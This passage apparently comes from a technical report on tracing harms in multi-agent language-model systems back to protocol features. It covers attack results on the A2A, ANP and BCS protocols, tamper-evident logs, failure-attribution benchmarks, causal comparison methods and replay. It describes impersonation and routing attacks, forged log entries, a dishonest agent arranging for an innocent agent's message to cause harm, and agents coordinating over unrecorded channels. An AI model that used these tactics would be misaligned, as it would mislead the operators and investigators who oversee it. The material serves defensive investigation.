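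Liu and colleagues therefore report two rates. Local success is the share of completed pairs in which the attack achieves its immediate aim at the protocol boundary. Conversion is the share of those successes that then change the task's outcome. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Attack | Protocol | Local success | Conversion into harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority in a message's content | A2A | 98.1–99.9% | 88.9–91.7% |
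| False authority in a message's content | ANP | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| Unauthorised routing | A2A | 96.9–99.8% | 72.5–75.0% |
| Unauthorised routing | ANP | 56.7–66.7% | 92.7–100% |
| Unauthorised routing | BCS | 48.3–66.7% | 100% |

Attacks often succeed locally 90 per cent of the time or more, but this rate is a poor guide to harm. With GLM-5.2 on ANP, false content got through 97.3 per cent of the time, but only about 7 per cent of attacks did harm. Routing attacks got through less often, but about 67 per cent of them did harm, because later agents rarely brought a task back once it was on the wrong path. An investigator who finds a breach in the log therefore also needs records of the later stages to show that the breach led to harm.

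The same kind of attack succeeds much more often on A2A than on ANP. Liu and colleagues suggest that ANP limits the spread of false content because it verifies the sender and the interface without giving the returned content any authority, so later agents ask for evidence. But the two protocols differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

The figures also need some caution because the harms are simulated and the model that ran the agents also judged unclear outcomes, so one misreading could affect both the agents' actions and the judgement of them. The paper reports a completion rate of 99.5 per cent for one model on A2A identity attacks, but each model ran 50 pairs, so one run of each task would allow only steps of two percentage points. Repeated runs could explain this, but the paper mentions none. The large gaps deserve more weight than the exact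 percentages.

### Finding the responsible agent

To test the value of better records, the researchers gave a language model two versions of the log from each harmful run and asked it to name the responsible agent. One version contained what the protocol's software normally records. The other added links between the selection of a participant, the delivery of its message, the use of that message and the effect. With the links, the model's average F1 score rose from 29.7 per cent to 95.5 per cent. F1 is high only if the model names the responsible agents and few others.

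The normal logs differed greatly in value. A2A's scored 20.0 per cent, and ANP's scored zero because they cover identity checks and calls but do not connect a result with the agent that used it. BCS, where a central service has access to the membership and routing of every session, scored 69.0 per cent. But it scored only 11.1 per cent for identity attacks, because its logs recorded an agent's membership of a session but not whether the agent had the authority for its role.

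For every pair in the benchmark, the right answer is set in advance as the participant that planted the deviation, never a protocol feature, so the score of 95.5 per cent measures success at finding a planted culprit. The extra links still help attribute a harm to a protocol feature. In the transfer case, they show two points where a different design would have broken the chain. The protocol could have checked the new address before the request went out, or kept a label on the adviser's document to show that it was only advice.

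### Testing the missing check

Liu and colleagues also tested a protocol with an added check, which they call a Guard. It checks what a message is about to do against its sender's identity, its permitted scope and the task. The Guard can let the message through, restrict its use, request fresh evidence, or reject it and look for another route. Any restriction stays with the message in later hand-offs. The test used 195 finance pairs and one model, MiniMax-M3.

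With the Guard, local success fell from 86.1 to 53.8 per cent, and conversion from 65.5 to 31.2 per cent. Conversion counts only the attacks that still succeed locally, so the harm rate is a clearer measure. The harm rate, found by multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results, is roughly 58 per cent without the Guard and 16 per cent with it. These figures are approximate because each class figure is already an average. If the feature is the absence of the Guard, the formula for the probability of necessity gives about 0.7 for these simulated attacks.

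That figure is for the whole Guard, which acts at discovery, routing, use and reuse. The separate results suggest that its parts have different effects. On BCS, the Guard stopped every routing attack at the boundary. On ANP, 92.9 per cent of content attacks still got through, but none did harm. The Guard also halved the routing attacks that got through on ANP, but all the remaining ones led to harm. Attributing the improvement to one check would require repeating the test with the others switched off.

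The Guard also lowered the share of pairs in which both runs finished, from 99.8 to 95.1 per cent, and to 76.7 per cent for capability attacks on BCS. The paper doesn't separate unfinished legitimate tasks from unfinished attacks. In the worst case, where all the losses are legitimate tasks, the Guard would interrupt more than 100 legitimate tasks for each harm it prevented if one task in 1,000 were under attack. A platform's operators might accept such interruptions if attacks were frequent, but probably not if they were rare.

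### What fuller traces add

An easier improvement is to record what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested this on 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent with separate modules. For each failure, experts marked the responsible component and the decisive step. The researchers then tested whether a language-model tool that could search the trace would identify the same component and step.

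| What the tool could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without information on the task, configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of 76 per cent is a rise of 13 percentage points, from 17 to 30 per cent of steps identified correctly. Even with the full trace, the tool picked the wrong step in most cases. It also had the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may lack. Letting it re-run parts of the system raised the share only to 33 per cent. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the experts' labels, since the experts agreed only moderately well when they first judged the step independently.

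The second row of the table is the most relevant to protocol features. The information withheld there includes the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the design of the system. Without it, scores fell by nine points on agents and seven on steps. The test removed all of this information at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the coordination rules.

The rules also affect which step is labeled decisive. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses it, the decisive step is the checker's miss. The invention itself would be the decisive step if the design had no checker. An investigator who reads only the label will not see that it depended on the design.

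### Signed records and Audita

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs. After a serious harm, whoever holds them may have a reason to change them. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to deal with falsified and missing records. Du and Chen's system, Audita, makes changes to logs detectable.

Each message in Audita contains its author, its content, the effect the author intends, and a list of the earlier messages it acts on. The author signs the message with a private key. The list identifies each earlier message by its hash, a short code that is calculated from the message's text and changes if anyone alters it. At regular intervals, a recorder combines the hashes of all new messages into a single hash, links it to the previous combined hash, and publishes it. The machine's vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator can each keep a copy, so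 none of them can rewrite the record without detection.

After an incident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that software can test, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita follows the citations backwards from the harm and drops any command whose effect never reached it. It then grades the remaining commands by degree of responsibility, along with any command that somebody had a duty to send but didn't. Before reporting a cause, it re-runs the incident without that cause and checks that the risk of harm falls by a set margin.

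Du and Chen tested this on language-model agents that solve school mathematics problems together. They measured error as the distance between the reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones. The error was 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need the right answers, 0.223 for Shapley values, and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. On simulated robot accidents, Audita's error was zero. They calculated the true degrees there by the same kind of counterfactual re-running that Audita uses, so the zero error shows that Audita applies its definition of responsibility correctly, but doesn't show whether that definition is right.

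In 300 of the accidents, Audita blamed no agent. Language models that judged the same accidents blamed one every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. An investigator who asks a language model to read a log should expect it to blame an agent whether or not one was at fault.

In tests, forged entries framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts when the record was unsigned, but did not change the result when it was signed. Deleted messages made Audita's answer less precise, because it then reports a range of possible degrees, but the range always contained the true value. A dishonest agent with a valid key is harder to handle, because it can arrange to do harm only if an innocent agent's message is present, which makes that message a real but-for cause. Audita then reports the innocent agent as involved but not at fault, because that agent broke none of its declared duties.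 This verdict depends on which duties were declared, and changing only the list of duties changed the finding of fault in 69.8 per cent of cases.

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

1. The operator can re-run the system exactly, with the same model and the same random choices. With commercial models that run on a vendor's servers, this usually fails, and the re-run gives only statistical support.
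2. Agents influence each other only through the recorded channel.
3. Nobody steals a signing key.

The second assumption matters most for protocol features. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination to an unrecorded channel, 15.7 per cent of the responsibility became invisible. This did not lead Audita to blame any innocent agent in 1,200 trials, but the hidden cause may be the feature under suspicion, such as a shared folder.

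Monitoring from outside the agents can close part of this gap. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes AgentSight, a tool that monitors model traffic and system activity at the operating-system level and matches the two. Such a tool could record which agent's program opened which file, but it can't monitor activity on another company's machines. Wang and colleagues also found that few methods combine outside observation with a detailed record of what the agents were doing.

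### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must let its provider and users monitor how it works. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period.

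An amending law of July 2026 postponed this obligation, which Du and Chen describe as already in force. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The earlier date would probably apply to a group of agents that decides on personal loans. The duties probably do not apply to a coordinator that pays a company's suppliers.

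For most high-risk systems, the Act states the purpose of the logs but not the exact fields they must contain. It doesn't expressly require a record of which message an agent used or which protocol settings were in force. If two companies' agents work together, each company could keep a lawful log that nobody can match to the other company's log. The minimum retention period is also short. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the company may lawfully have deleted the log by then.

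## From a suspect step in the logs to a suspect feature

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools that analyze the trace of a failed run and return a suspect agent and step. An investigator who suspects a protocol feature still has to find which rule shaped that step, then compare how often harm occurs with and without the rule.

### How automated failure attribution works

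Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem of failure attribution and published its first benchmark, Who&When, with failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The input is the task the agents were given and the trace of their run, as a numbered list of steps. The output is one agent's name and one step number.

The correct step is the one with the "decisive error". An error is decisive if the failed run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action at that step, with everything before it unchanged and the run continuing from there. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. This is the but-for test applied to one agent's action, although the tools usually judge it by reading the trace, without re-running anything.

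Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, give the example of a team of agents that has to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returns Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. The misreading is the decisive error, but someone who checks only the final answer will first notice the mistake there.

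Researchers score the tools by agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the tool names the same agent as the human experts, and step accuracy, the same share for steps. Steps are harder to identify than agents because each run has more of them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on runs collected from the same two families of systems as Who&When, with an average of 33 steps in the hand-built teams and 8 in the automatically assembled ones. A random guess would find the step about 3 per cent of the time in the hand-built teams and 12 per cent in the automatically assembled ones.

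Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the error in a trace. The model read the whole trace at once, went through it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. Their best-known results are 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the responsible agent, from reading the whole trace, and 14.2 per cent in identifying the faulty step, from going step by step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* attributes the difference between methods to the context each question needs. Choosing between agents requires knowing what all of them did, but models often miss a particular detail in a long text, which makes a single faulty step hard to find.

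### Accuracy in 2026

Later work has mostly tried to obtain more training data or better evidence. *AgenTracer*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, produced labelled failures automatically, by replaying failed runs with corrections and by planting faults in successful ones, and trained a small model on the results. The model beat large commercial models of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent on Who&When. Giving its diagnoses to existing multi-agent systems as feedback raised their performance by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent. This suggests that the diagnoses help with repairs, though a hint can help a team of agents without identifying the true cause.

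Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, insert one error there and let the run continue to failure. They therefore know the label in advance and don't need an expert to infer it from the trace.

Guo and colleagues tested eight methods on Who&When and on three parts of Who&When Pro. Their own method, BLADE, first identifies which earlier events each event depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. It then checks the most important hand-offs to see whether the receiving agent misread its source, accepted it without checking, passed on an existing error or corrected one. Finally, it uses these findings and the whole trace to choose the decisive step. The table compares BLADE with the simplest method, which reads the whole trace at once. Each cell gives agent accuracy, then step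 accuracy.

| Runs | Whole trace at once | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | 50.0% / 24.1% | 58.6% / 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 64.3% / 50.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One (one agent directs the others) | 80.4% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN (agents debate) | 59.9% / 52.6% | 59.2% / 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT (agents work in a pipeline) | 46.9% / 54.3% | 65.4% / 65.4% |

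Step accuracy has improved since 2025. Over the whole of Who&When, BLADE finds about 47 per cent of the steps, and even the simplest method finds about 42 per cent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had already tried that simplest method, so much of the progress must come from better models.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Guo and colleagues rebuilt every rival method on one model, Jev, which chooses between fixed options and writes no free text. At least one rival lost tools it normally uses. On the 58 hand-built runs, BLADE leads the simplest method by four. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also claims the best results on Who&When, with a method that looks for the decisive step by examining a language model's internal activity as the model reads the trace.

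The first two rows of the table are the better guide to a real incident, because those failures arose naturally. The first and third rows both come from Magentic-One, but BLADE finds 31 per cent of the natural errors and 81 per cent of the planted ones. Run length explains part of this gap, since BLADE's score on planted errors falls to 56 per cent in runs with more than seven agent steps. Planted errors also stand out more. When BLADE flags a step where an agent misused its source, that step is the decisive one in 59.5 per cent of cases on the planted Magentic-One runs and 11.9 per cent on Who&When.

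Guo and colleagues also found that the files of Who&When Pro contain clues to some of the answers. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of its instructions, and in 636 of 811 runs the one event that differs from its ledger entry is the planted error. The researchers removed such clues before testing. A tool that could read them might score highly without being able to diagnose failures.

### Disagreement between experts

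All these scores assume that each failure has a single step to blame. To test this, In and colleagues asked three experienced engineers to mark, independently, every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the agents should have done. In one example, an engineer expected the agents to search the web first and marked the step where they wrote code instead. Another engineer thought starting with code was acceptable and marked a later step. They were answering different causal questions because each compared what happened with a different alternative.

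In and colleagues therefore score a tool on how closely its ranking of steps matches the ranking by number of votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model on the hand-built runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. On the automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random ranking. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated language models by counting reasonable answers as wrong.

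That conclusion is probably too strong. A ranking score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with the share of steps a tool gets exactly right, and 0.44 still leaves a lot of room for error. Some of the single votes may also be one engineer's mistakes rather than a different point of view. But the benchmark shows that an investigator should ask for several candidate steps, each with the action the agent should have taken. Sampling several models helps, because on both kinds of system, combinations of three models from different developers matched the engineers better than three samples from any one of them.

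### From the step to the rule behind it

A protocol feature can't be the answer in any of these tests. In and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a set of agents, its possible states, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for whose turn it is. The turn rule is a protocol feature, but a tool can only output step numbers. Jin and colleagues narrow the choice further by considering only actions that a model took. In Who&When Pro, the planted error is always a single step, and the rules stay the same before and after it. BLADE must choose a step for every run, even when all the agents behaved sensibly under a bad rule.

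The suspect step is still a good place to start looking for the rule. At any step, the protocol determines which agent acts, what it can see, what form its message must take, and what must happen before anyone relies on that message. In the example of the presidents' birthplaces, the agent had to restate a result that a program had already produced correctly. The suspect feature could be that agents pass results on in their own words, and the alternative to compare it with is a rule that copies the program's output into a fixed field of the final answer. The agent misread the output, but under that rule its error wouldn't have reached the answer.

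One such case is only a reason for suspicion. BLADE's checks on hand-offs could help find a pattern across many runs at little cost. Guo and colleagues estimate that processing all 1,228 runs cost only about $1.90. An investigator could sort the misreadings by type of hand-off. If they are more common where agents restate results than where the software copies them, there is more reason to suspect the free wording. Because the checks examine how an agent used its source, an investigator can also apply them to runs that ended well, which provides the comparison that a list of failures lacks.

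Errors in the tool's choice of steps can distort a count of this kind. If it picks wrong steps at random, a real difference between two types of hand-off will look smaller than it is. If it tends to pick the step where a mistake becomes visible rather than the step where it was made, it will attribute too many failures to late steps, and a rule about final checks may be wrongly blamed. Reading a random sample of the traces by hand would reveal this kind of bias.

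### MAST and its 14 failure modes

Another approach is to label the kind of failure instead of its location. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read traces and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three groups, a scheme they call MAST. The right-hand column below adds protocol features an investigator might test for each group.

| Group | Failure modes | Features to test |
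|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring one's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | How much history each agent receives; who may end a run |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | What a hand-off must contain; whether the recipient must respond to each point |
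| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | Whether a result needs an independent check before it counts |

The failure modes that point most directly to coordination design are loss of history, not knowing when to stop, withheld information and missing checks, because a rule could supply what was absent. An agent that acts against its own reasoning would probably do so under any protocol. Most modes could come from either the agent or the protocol. If an agent doesn't mention that a supplier has changed its bank account, the agent may have overlooked the change, or the hand-off form may have had no place for it.

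The name of a failure category doesn't establish whether a protocol feature caused the failure. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents for industrial maintenance, sorted about 881 traces using a scheme of 14 failure modes and found system design to be the most common source of failure. But all the traces used the same arrangement of agents, so the count cannot show whether another arrangement would have failed less often. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), summarising MAST's results on more than 1,600 traces, ranks poor coordination and system design as at least as harmful as the errors of individual models. That ranking also rests on labels, but it is a good reason to investigate protocols.

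Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that no label assigned after the event can distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite MAST's finding that verification failures often occur in successful runs too, so counting them only in failed runs is weak evidence that they cause failure. The MAST study provides better evidence where Cemri, Pan and colleagues changed the design of systems and reported gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent, because this compares the same system under two designs.

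### Counting the harmless runs

As the earlier shared-folder example showed, a feature can appear in most leaks simply because most runs use it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp met the same problem in real data when they re-analysed ActBench, a safety benchmark with 24,000 traces. In ActBench, agents perform paired tasks, one harmless and one with an attack hidden in it. The researchers wanted to know which route to the agent makes attacks most dangerous. The hidden text could arrive in a reply from an outside service, or locally, in a file, a stored memory or a tool description.

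Replies from services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, which looks like strong evidence against them. But they also carried the attack in 225 of the 266 task pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label, or 84.6 per cent. The full counts make the comparison clearer:

| Route of the attack | Attack runs | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from services | 13,500 | 7,810 | 57.9% |
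| Local files, memory and tool descriptions | 2,460 | 1,389 | 56.5% |

The tasks on the two routes also differed in the type of risky behaviour and the method of attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp adjusted for both and reported the remaining difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the odds are equal on both routes. The adjusted ratio was 1.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore consistent with no difference between the routes, but also with service replies doubling the odds of a successful attack or cutting them by more than a third.

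Even with a narrower interval, the comparison would have had other problems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find the moment when the agent first encountered the hidden text in 97 per cent of the service runs but only 69 per cent of the local ones. Among the runs where they could find it, local attacks succeeded more often, at 65.8 against 58.5 per cent, the reverse of the order across all runs. The harmless versions of the tasks also failed at different rates, 13.5 per cent for service and 8.8 per cent for local, so the tasks weren't equally hard.

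Before calculating any success rates, Pakhomov and Nijkamp set conditions that the data had to meet, including a minimum of 70 per cent for finding the first exposure on each route. The local route missed that minimum by 17 runs, so they declared that these data could not answer the question. Incident investigators would do well to follow this practice, because after a harm somebody usually wants an answer, whether or not the data can support one.

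ActBench's designers decided how many tasks used each route, but on a live platform the operators decide, so confounding returns even when the investigator counts the harmless runs. To avoid it, the investigator needs a case where the feature changed for a reason unrelated to the risk of harm.

### Comparisons that live systems supply

Platforms often change their rules, and these changes can partly replace an experiment that nobody is allowed to run. They come in four common forms.

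A rule change applies to everyone from a certain date. It allows a comparison of the harm rate before and after, but anything else that happened around that date could explain the difference. If a platform adds a check on approvals in the same week that a vendor updates the agents' model, a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

In a staged rollout, a platform gives a new version to some of its customers first, usually to catch faults before they spread. The customers still waiting show what would have happened without the change. If the platform chooses the order at random, the rollout is a randomized experiment while it lasts, but if it starts with the customers who complained the most, the groups differ from the start. So the log of settings should also record how the platform chose the order.

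An unplanned outage can also remove a feature, as when a shared memory fails for three hours. The timing probably has nothing to do with how risky the work was, which is a great advantage. But the outage shows the effect of losing the memory suddenly, and agents that expect a memory may fail in ways that agents designed to work without one would not. The fault behind the outage may also have slowed down other services.

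With staggered adoption, operators decide for themselves when to switch to a new version, as will often happen with public standards. For example, servers and clients can switch to the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol at different times. This allows many comparisons, but the operators who switch first are likely to be more careful, or to have better engineers, than those who switch last.

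### Difference-in-differences

Investigators usually analyse such changes with difference-in-differences. They measure how much the harm rate changed in the group that received the new rule, and subtract the change in a group that did not.

Suppose the payment platform introduces the check on the sender's authority for group A on 1 June and for group B in the autumn. The figures below are invented and show wrongful payments per 10,000 runs.

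| Group | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the check from 1 June | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| B, without the check | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| Difference in the changes | | | −12 |

Comparing A before and after the check suggests that the check prevented 16 wrongful payments per 10,000 runs, while comparing A with B in July suggests it prevented only two. Difference-in-differences gives 12, because it accounts for A's higher starting rate and for the fall of four in B, which didn't have the check.

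The calculation implies that A would have had 36 wrongful payments per 10,000 runs in July without the check. If the protocol feature is the absence of the check, we can use this figure to calculate the probability of necessity, which is (36 − 24) / 36, or one third, on the same assumptions as before.

The estimate is imprecise when harms are rare. If each figure in the table came from 20,000 runs, the 95 per cent interval would range from roughly 27 fewer wrongful payments per 10,000 runs to three more, a range that includes zero. With 100,000 runs per figure, it would range from about 19 fewer to five fewer. Both intervals treat every run as independent, but runs by the same customer usually resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

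The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the check, the harm rate in A would have changed by the same amount as in B. Nobody can observe this directly. Suppose the platform chose A because its harm rate was unusually high in May, and its normal rate is 30, like B's. A's rate would then probably have fallen to about 26 by July without the check, in which case the check prevented two wrongful payments per 10,000 runs instead of 12.

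Two tests can make the assumption more or less believable. If A and B rose and fell together in the months before May, it is more plausible that they would have continued to. The investigator can also repeat the calculation for a harm that the check couldn't affect, such as paying the same genuine invoice twice. If duplicate payments also fell much more in A than in B, something other than the check must have changed in A.

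When operators adopt a check at different times, comparing late adopters with early ones can make a useful check look harmful. Suppose some operators introduced the check in January, and their harm rate is still falling by six a month in June as they learn to use it. Others introduce it in June, and their rate falls by four that month. Compared with the early group, the late group appears to do worse by two. Comparing new adopters only with operators that have not yet adopted the check avoids this error.

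### When the groups affect each other

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the rule in one group doesn't affect the other group. Agents on the same platform often violate this assumption, as discussed under live experiments, so the method can overestimate or underestimate the rule's effect.

In the payment platform example, suppose the two groups are the same size. Without the check, A would have had 36 wrongful payments per 10,000 runs in July, and B would have had 26. The check stops 12 of them in A, but all 12 go through in B instead, so A now has 24 and B has 38. A's rate has fallen by 16 since May and B's has risen by eight, so the method gives a reduction of 24. Yet the two groups together have as many wrongful payments as they would have had without the check.

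Suppose the check also deletes false approvals from a memory that both groups share, so that wrongful payments in B fall from 30 per 10,000 runs in May to 18 in July. A again falls by 16, but B falls by 12, so the method estimates a reduction of only four. In fact, the check prevented 12 wrongful payments per 10,000 runs in A and eight in B. The method subtracts the eight from the 12, so the more payments the check prevents in B, the smaller its estimated effect.

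As in an experiment, the remedy is to compare groups that have no contact with each other. The comparison is more informative if the share of operators with the check varies across groups. If operators without the check suffer more harm in groups where half the others have it than in groups where nobody does, the harm is moving to them. Comparing total harm in groups where everyone has the check with total harm in groups where nobody does shows the effect of adopting it across a whole system. These comparisons work only if unrecorded channels between the groups are few or weak, and logs alone are not enough to confirm that.

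### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists have made a comparison of this kind for software that sets prices automatically. In a 2024 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu examined whether such software raised margins at German petrol stations, where it had become widely available around 2017. A station's margin is the difference between the price of fuel and its wholesale cost.

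No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter. This method is practical when an operator won't disclose its settings, but it can misidentify adopters. When one station installs the software, a manager across the road who sets prices by hand may start changing them more often in response, and then both stations can look like adopters.

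Stations also choose whether to adopt, and those that expect higher margins may be more likely to. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions made by each brand's headquarters. If a brand's stations elsewhere have adopted, the local station is more likely to adopt too, for reasons that have little to do with its local market. Using only this part of the variation in adoption removes much of the influence of local conditions, provided that the brand's decision doesn't affect local margins in some other way, such as through a loyalty scheme introduced at the same time.

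Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted. A 2020 working version, which predates the journal's review, put the increase in two-station markets at 28 per cent and reported that it began about a year after both stations had adopted.

Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, so better demand prediction alone doesn't explain the increase. One program was not enough to raise margins either, since they stayed flat in two-station markets where only one station had adopted the software. The results fit better with programs that learn to stop undercutting each other, though they don't show how the programs learned to do so. The study also avoids much of the interference problem, because it treats each local market as a unit and compares markets where none, some or all of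 the stations have adopted.

However, the study identifies the effect of adopting the software, not the effect of any one feature. A station that installs a pricing program gains at the same time faster reactions, automatic monitoring of rivals and a new rule for choosing prices. Possible remedies include banning the software, limiting how often a price may change and requiring a different pricing rule, but the comparison can't show which would work best.

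One likely protocol feature, fast public price reporting, did not vary between stations. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes to a public transparency office, which passes them on to consumer apps almost immediately. This makes it easy for pricing programs to track each other's prices and respond. But stations with and without the software reported under the same rule, so comparing them cannot show whether fast public reporting contributed to the higher margins. Testing this would require markets where the same software operates with slower public reporting or none.

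A platform for language-model agents could do better on some points, because its operator knows exactly who switched on which feature and when. The operator could introduce a shared memory in some separate groups of customers, a check on approvals in others, and both or neither in the rest, so that the effects of the two features could be separated in the data. But the effect at the petrol stations took a year to appear, and the agents' models may change several times in that period. Unless the log of settings also records each model update, the operator may blame a new rule for a harm caused by a change of model.

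## Re-running the incident with one thing changed

If every run on a platform used the same shared memory, the records contain no runs without it, so the investigator has to create some. Replay creates them from the record of a single incident. Each replay starts from circumstances that have already led to harm, so harm is usually far more common among replays than on the platform as a whole. A few dozen replays in each group, with and without the shared memory, can then be enough, whereas a live experiment on a rare harm would need hundreds of thousands of runs per group.

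### Restoring, changing and continuing

In the payment incident, an operator agent released a batch of payments after a service with no authority had approved it. A replay that tests the false approval has four steps:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the approval reached the operator, including the accounts, the files, the settings and every agent's message history.
2. Remove the approval and change nothing else.
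3. Let the agents continue to the end of the task, and repeat this many times, because a language model can respond differently each time.
4. Do the same equally often with the approval left in, and compare the harm rates.

An investigator can restore the state by loading a saved copy of it, or by running the system again from the start and giving it the replies it received the first time. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a tool called SymTrace that uses the second method. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to a model or a tool, together with the reply. To replay the run, it restarts the agents on the original task and compares each new request with the recorded one. If they match, the agent receives the recorded reply, and if they don't, the replay stops. At the chosen point, SymTrace applies the change and lets the models and tools answer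 live.

Without step 4, an investigator would compare the altered run only with the original. That comparison can mislead, because a failure may disappear on a re-run even when nothing has been changed. Luan and colleagues re-ran 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks with the model's temperature at 0, the setting that makes a model pick its most probable word each time. The same failure came back 68 per cent of the time when they re-ran whole tasks, and 81 per cent of the time when SymTrace held the earlier part of the run fixed. So the failure disappeared in nearly a fifth of the SymTrace replays although nobody had repaired anything, and an investigator who had altered a message in those replays would have credited the alteration.

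Re-running whole tasks succeeded for only 6.9 per cent of the failed runs, even with three attempts each, so most of the failures that disappeared had been replaced by other failures. An investigator therefore has to decide in advance whether a replay that loses the same money in a different way counts as the same harm.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the unchanged replay in its scoring. It tests how well language models diagnose the failures of an agent that handles refunds and stock for a simulated online shop. The diagnosing model picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from the original one, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. Before each change, the software checks that the restored run reproduces every recorded tool result byte for byte.

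Even with this strict restoration, they had to discard 16 of their 78 failures because the agent succeeded in at least two of five replays of its own original action. It had failed each of those tasks in at least two of three earlier attempts. On the failures they kept, unchanged replays succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time, and the best diagnosing model raised success by 51 percentage points.

### Why recorded runs rarely repeat exactly

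A replay is exact if an unchanged run repeats the original step for step. It matches only in distribution if individual replays differ from the original but each outcome occurs as often as it would if the live system continued from the same point. Exact replay allows a claim about one run, such as that this payment would not have gone out given the same chance events. Replay that matches only in distribution allows claims only about how often such payments would go out.

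Models that run on a vendor's servers seldom allow exact replay. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives two reasons why their output varies even at temperature 0. Computers round when they add, so the total depends slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. Servers also process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects the calculations. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and everything the agent writes afterwards depends on that word. Shah adds that users can't set the temperature on some current models.

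Fixing the seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, should prevent the deliberate part of this variation, but it may not do so on a vendor's service. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three recorded requests to a hosted model, byte-for-byte identical and with the same seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls exactly. Four replies are a small sample, and the differences could have arisen anywhere between the researchers and the model, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) likewise treats a seed as useful information, not a guarantee of repetition.

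Replaying recorded replies avoids the problem as long as the agents make the same requests as in the original run. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each reply under a hash of the entire request, including the instructions and tool definitions, and returns it whenever an identical request comes up. In strict mode, it reports the first event that differs from the record. The replay is therefore exact up to the change, but after that the agents make new requests that have no recorded reply.

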